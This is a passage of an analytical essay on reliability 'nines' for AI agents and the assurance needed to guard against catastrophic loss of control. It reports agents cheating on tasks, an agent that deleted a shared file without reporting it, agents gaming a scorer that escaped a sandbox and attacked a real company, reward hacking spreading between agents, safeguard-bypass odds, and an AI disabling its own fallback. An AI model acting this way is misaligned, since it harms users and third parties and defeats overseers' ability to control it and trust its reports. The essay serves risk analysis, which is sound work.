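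Office work is messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of agents. The trend implied that by September 2026 the best models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work, about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, about 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours was extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, so part of the gap may come from the forecast.

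OpenAI's agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Under a constant failure rate, an agent that succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks would succeed on 3.5% of three-hour ones. OpenAI's agents do far better than that, so many of their failures on short tasks have little to do with length. Some of those tasks may be impossible, an objection that Naam acknowledges. If one task in ten were impossible, no agent could get past one nine, however long its *T*.

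### Buying nines with votes

Developers can also add nines without a better model by running an agent several times and taking a vote. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Khush Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) tested this on invoices, customer support tickets and contracts. The system splits a job into small steps and gives each step to several cheap models from different companies. It then groups the answers that mean the same thing and picks one from the largest group. A single model got 5% of steps wrong. With five votes the error rate fell to 0.11%, and with up to 13 votes on disputed steps the paper reports 3.4 errors per million, or 5.5 nines.

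If errors are independent, a majority of *n* votes is wrong with probability equal to the sum, over every *j* greater than *n*/2, of

C(*n*, *j*) 0.05^*j* 0.95^(*n*−*j*)

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* votes are wrong. This gives 0.12% for five votes and one in a million for 13. Each pair of extra votes cuts errors about sixfold, so a nine costs between two and three more runs, whichever nine it is. Voting would then follow Karpathy's rule almost exactly.

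However, the models' errors were not independent. Patel and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.08 between models from different companies, and about 0.4 between runs of the same model. Their formula for the highest possible error rate at a correlation *ρ* is *ρ* times the error rate of one model plus (1 − *ρ*) times the error rate of a vote with independent errors. With 13 votes and a *ρ* of 0.08, this gives 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million instead of 3.4. They write that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but they rearranged the formula incorrectly. The correct figure for 13 votes is about 0.00005.

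The true error rate could be lower than the formula's upper limit. But more votes can't remove the shared part of the error, just as more backups can't remove common-cause failures. The researchers found that voting failed when a task was ambiguous or needed knowledge that none of the models had.

### The decade of agents

In the October 2025 interview, Karpathy predicted that agents people would hire like an employee or an intern were about a decade away, or around 2035. He called this an intuition from 15 years of watching predictions in AI, and said the march of nines had shaped it.

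Less than a year later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By that definition, the intern arrived about nine years early. But people at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results, and a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours is only 0.27 nines.

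Agents are weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. An agent can still be worth using at these levels if someone reviews its work, as programmers do with coding assistants. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a good assistant but is unacceptable when nobody checks its work.

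## How many nines AI safety measures need

Some AI researchers want far more nines from advanced AI than today's agents have, because people may get no chance to correct a system that has escaped their control. The best-known figure comes from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, whom Whitworth interviewed in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. Russell reasoned that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, which is eight to nine nines per year.

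Engineers can learn from a nuclear meltdown and build a safer reactor, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Russell compares advanced AI to an untested plane that everyone in the world boards and that never lands. His limit is also less extreme than it looks. With about 8.2 billion people alive, an extinction risk of one in 100 million a year amounts to 82 expected deaths a year, and one in a billion to about eight, not counting people who would have been born later.

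Still, the limit is a judgment and doesn't follow from the meltdown figure. Koch, a newspaper columnist, reports a version of Russell's argument in which the accepted meltdown risk is one in a million, ten times higher, while the extinction limit is still one in 100 million. The limit also ignores benefits. If AI saved 8,200 lives a year, which seems a modest hope for new medicines, that benefit would justify an extinction risk of one in a million, counting only people now alive. To defend a stricter limit, Russell has to give weight to future generations or to consent. He does raise consent, asking who gave companies the right to risk everyone's life without permission.

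Russell told Whitworth that current AI is "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The article lists estimates of catastrophe from three chief executives: 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google, 20% from Elon Musk of xAI and 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Dividing 10% to 25% by Russell's limits gives 10 million to 250 million, far more than he said. But the executives were not giving annual risks, and Amodei's figure was for catastrophic harm, which may not mean extinction. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% a year, and dividing that by Russell's limits gives almost exactly his range. Spread over a decade, it is about 1% a year, which makes the result ten times larger. In both cases, the executives' estimates are at least five nines short of his standard.

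### Limits in other fields

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants AI companies to calculate the odds of losing control of a superhuman system before they build it. He follows the example of Arthur Compton, who weighed the chance that the first atomic bomb test would set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Tegmark cites Compton's figure as slightly less than one in three million, or 6.5 nines for a single test. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, wrote "three in one million", which is 5.5 nines.

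Tegmark and three MIT colleagues began such a calculation in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which modeled weaker AI systems overseeing a much stronger one in four games. The overseers did best in a debate game, where they succeeded 51.7% of the time, or 0.3 nines. In a war game, they succeeded 9.4% of the time.

Regulators in other fields accept very different risks:

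| Event | Accepted risk | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the crew on a NASA commercial flight | 1 in 270 per 210-day mission | 2.4 |
| Industrial accident in Britain that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 per year | 3.7 |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 9 |
| Human extinction, in Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year | 8 to 9 |

An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year has 5.5 nines over the year, so Russell asks for about three nines more than aviation does for one aircraft. Astronauts also volunteer for a risk they understand.

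The British limit comes from the Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which based it on a study of the refineries and chemical plants around Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. It works out at 0.01 expected deaths a year. With 8.2 billion people at risk, the same number of expected deaths would allow an extinction risk of about one in 800 billion a year, or 11.9 nines, which is stricter than Russell's standard.

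### What current tests measure

Nobody has measured the yearly chance of losing control of AI. The closest public figures cover less serious misconduct. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs (2.1 nines), and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8% (0.2 nines), according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The margins of error are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, or between 1.1 and 1.9 nines.

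These rates don't carry over to everyday use, because the average gives every scenario the same weight, however rarely it comes up at work, and many real tasks offer no tempting way to cheat. If only one task in a hundred did, an agent that cheated on 0.8% of those would have 4.1 nines overall. The measured rates can also be too low, because a test may miss cheating. For that reason, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, treats its counts as lower bounds.

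Estimating the risk of catastrophe from the rate of cheating is even harder. In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent that was asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using, and didn't report it. That is a nuisance, and nobody knows what fraction of such acts would lead to a disaster. The fraction may also change, because AISI warns, according to The Decoder, that the consequences could grow with the models' abilities even if the cheating rate stays constant. In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to fool the scorer of a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a real company. A low cheating rate is good news, but there is no known way to calculate from it how many nines of safety we have against extinction.

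Failure rates are easier to relate to exposure in cases of deliberate misuse, because the attacker chooses the number of tries. Gray Swan puts the chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on biological weapons at 2.9% per attempt. If attempts were independent, 24 of them would give about an even chance of at least one success.

### Whether tests can show eight nines

By the rule of three, eight nines per year would take 300 million years of operation without a failure. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose that an observer starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and then sees it run for a time *t* without failing. The chance that it gets through a further time *s* is

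*t* / (*t* + *s*)

A year without a failure therefore gives only even odds that the next year will also be free of failures. Eight nines over the coming year would require about 100 million years without a failure. Running many copies in parallel would not shorten that wait, because losing control of AI would affect the whole world, and we have only one world to observe.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered whether backups could reduce the testing needed. An engineer who tests two programs to a modest standard can multiply their failure rates only with evidence that the two rarely fail together, and collecting that evidence takes as much testing as the engineer hoped to avoid.

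Aviation gets past the limit by relying on knowledge of the design as well as on tests. If analysis gives a probability *q* that a system has no dangerous fault, the system will survive any amount of use with probability at least *q*. But an analysis that is 99% likely to be right guarantees only two nines by itself. Compton's figure has the same problem, since a physicist's chance of having made a mistake was surely higher than one in three million.

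In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby write that this kind of assurance needs a nearly complete understanding of the critical parts, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, some of them conventional software, that block dangerous actions. They admit that these guards often need AI themselves. A self-driving car's guard, for example, has to recognize other vehicles.

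Newer methods can predict rare failures from fewer tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated the probability that each of many prompts would produce a harmful answer, even when the model normally refused, and then extrapolated from the ten riskiest. In their formula, the number of nines on the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If a model has six nines on the worst of 100 prompts and four on the worst of 1,000, the formula predicts 2.7 on the worst of 10,000 and 1.8 on the worst of 100,000. In one test, they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

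Their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and they assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, an assumption that can fail badly. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested this type of forecast on toxic prompts from real conversations, scoring each prompt by the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

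Another method deliberately makes the failure more common. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjust a model's weights until it often produces the unwanted output, then correct for the change. If the altered model produces an output once in ten tries, and the change made that output 100 million times more likely, the original probability was one in a billion. Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, the 95th-percentile error on the smaller of their two models averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or 1.2 nines.

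Researchers can measure nine nines of reliability for an output they define in advance, from a fixed prompt, on small models (the larger of the two had 2.6 billion parameters). But loss of control has no such definition, and it could come about through long sequences of actions that nobody has thought to list.

### Whether test results carry over

Even a well-measured nine may hold only under the test conditions. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes argues that this is the main obstacle. A reader suggested aiming for 99.99% success on narrow problems, such as getting a language model to resist certain kinds of hacking in a single response. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometers an hour. The car could be 99.99% reliable there but 10% or 0% reliable at high speed in cold rain. He accepts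 that language models can be made very reliable at a specific task in a specific situation, but notes that nobody has built one that users can't trick into breaking its rules.

Even a little rain can greatly reduce the car's overall reliability. If one drive in 100 is in the rain and the car fails on 90% of those, it fails on about 0.9% of all drives and has two nines overall. More nines on the dry track would make almost no difference. To keep even three nines, the owner would have to limit rainy drives to about one in 1,000.

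This already happens with much simpler systems. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

For advanced AI, Byrnes expects a much larger shift. Companies have a strong incentive to build systems that can found and run businesses for years without supervision, doing things that nobody has thought of yet. Engineers can't write a specification for such work, and they can't rehearse the first time these systems could seize lasting power. He also doesn't think gradual progress would help, just as testing a nuclear weapon with a tenth of the yield would reveal little about whether the full-size weapon might ignite the atmosphere.

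The reader who suggested narrow targets replied that vehicle engineering is worth doing even though it doesn't solve every problem cars cause in society. Another reader thought engineers could specify the outcomes to prevent, and the system states that make those outcomes possible, instead of everything the system should do. Both replies work where an operator can keep a system within the conditions it was tested in. A bank can limit an agent to reading invoices, for example, and the nines measured on invoices will then mostly hold. Neither reply addresses Byrnes's point about a system whose value comes from doing new things.

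### Whether imperfect layers add up

Another reader of Byrnes's post, an engineer who has built services with up to five nines, was more hopeful. If 99.9% of AI systems behave well, the task resembles building reliable machines from unreliable parts, or honest institutions from fallible people. The AI systems in a data center can check one another in ways that a single system can't check itself. If each safeguard missed one failure in ten, independently of the others, eight safeguards together would give eight nines of reliability.

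The evidence on groups of AI agents is discouraging, though it comes from experiments with no real stakes. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. They gave the task to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's.

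The teams tested the finished program less often, so they noticed fewer of its dangerous errors, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they noticed. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that had the authority to fix anything. The gap was not universal. On a second task, about recommending news, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Still, agents on a team that share a model can be less independent than the arithmetic requires.

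Bad behavior can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six models. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

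Those last figures show how much of a second layer's benefit can be lost when failures are correlated. A checker that fails 2% of the time adds 1.7 nines if its failures are independent. If it fails 44% of the time when the agent it is checking has already failed, it adds only 0.36. A safeguard's value depends on how often it fails in the cases that reach it. Vaid studied teammates rather than dedicated checkers, so the true loss could be smaller, but developers can't assume the full 1.7. The guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend are more promising than extra copies of a model, because a simple program that blocks certain commands can't pick up bad behavior from the agents around it.

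### Limiting the harm

The demand for eight nines also assumes that an AI failure leads to catastrophe. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want a broad set of defenses, with aligning AI to human intentions as only one part. They consider society's resilience the most neglected part and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so good behavior by the best developers' models would not be enough. They also expect AI to transform society no faster than people and organizations can change, which would leave some time to prepare.

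Suppose a serious AI failure has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and the fallback plans fail one time in 1,000. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then one in 100,000, which is five nines of reliability, although the AI alone has only two. To reach eight nines, the fallback plans would need six, and proving that they have six runs into the same limits as proving it for the AI.

Resilience helps more with disasters that people can survive, because it can reduce the number of nines required. Russell's list of disasters includes a market crash, an attack on communications and a small engineered pandemic. Each could kill thousands or millions, but a country with manual controls, spare equipment and stocks of vaccine would lose far fewer people. If such measures kept the worst plausible accident to about 50 deaths, the British limit of 3.7 nines would be a better standard than Russell's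 eight.

Much of that preparation has not been done. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. This also weakens the hope that adoption will be slow enough to leave time to prepare.

Byrnes and Russell fear an AI that would act against the fallback itself. Unlike a power cut, which can't try to disable the backup generator, a system capable of planning might try to disable its fallback, and the two failures would then be far from independent. Kapoor and colleagues' approach therefore suits accidents, misuse and AI systems that people can still outmaneuver. Against an AI that could defeat every human defense, nearly all the nines would have to come from the AI itself, or from a decision not to build it.
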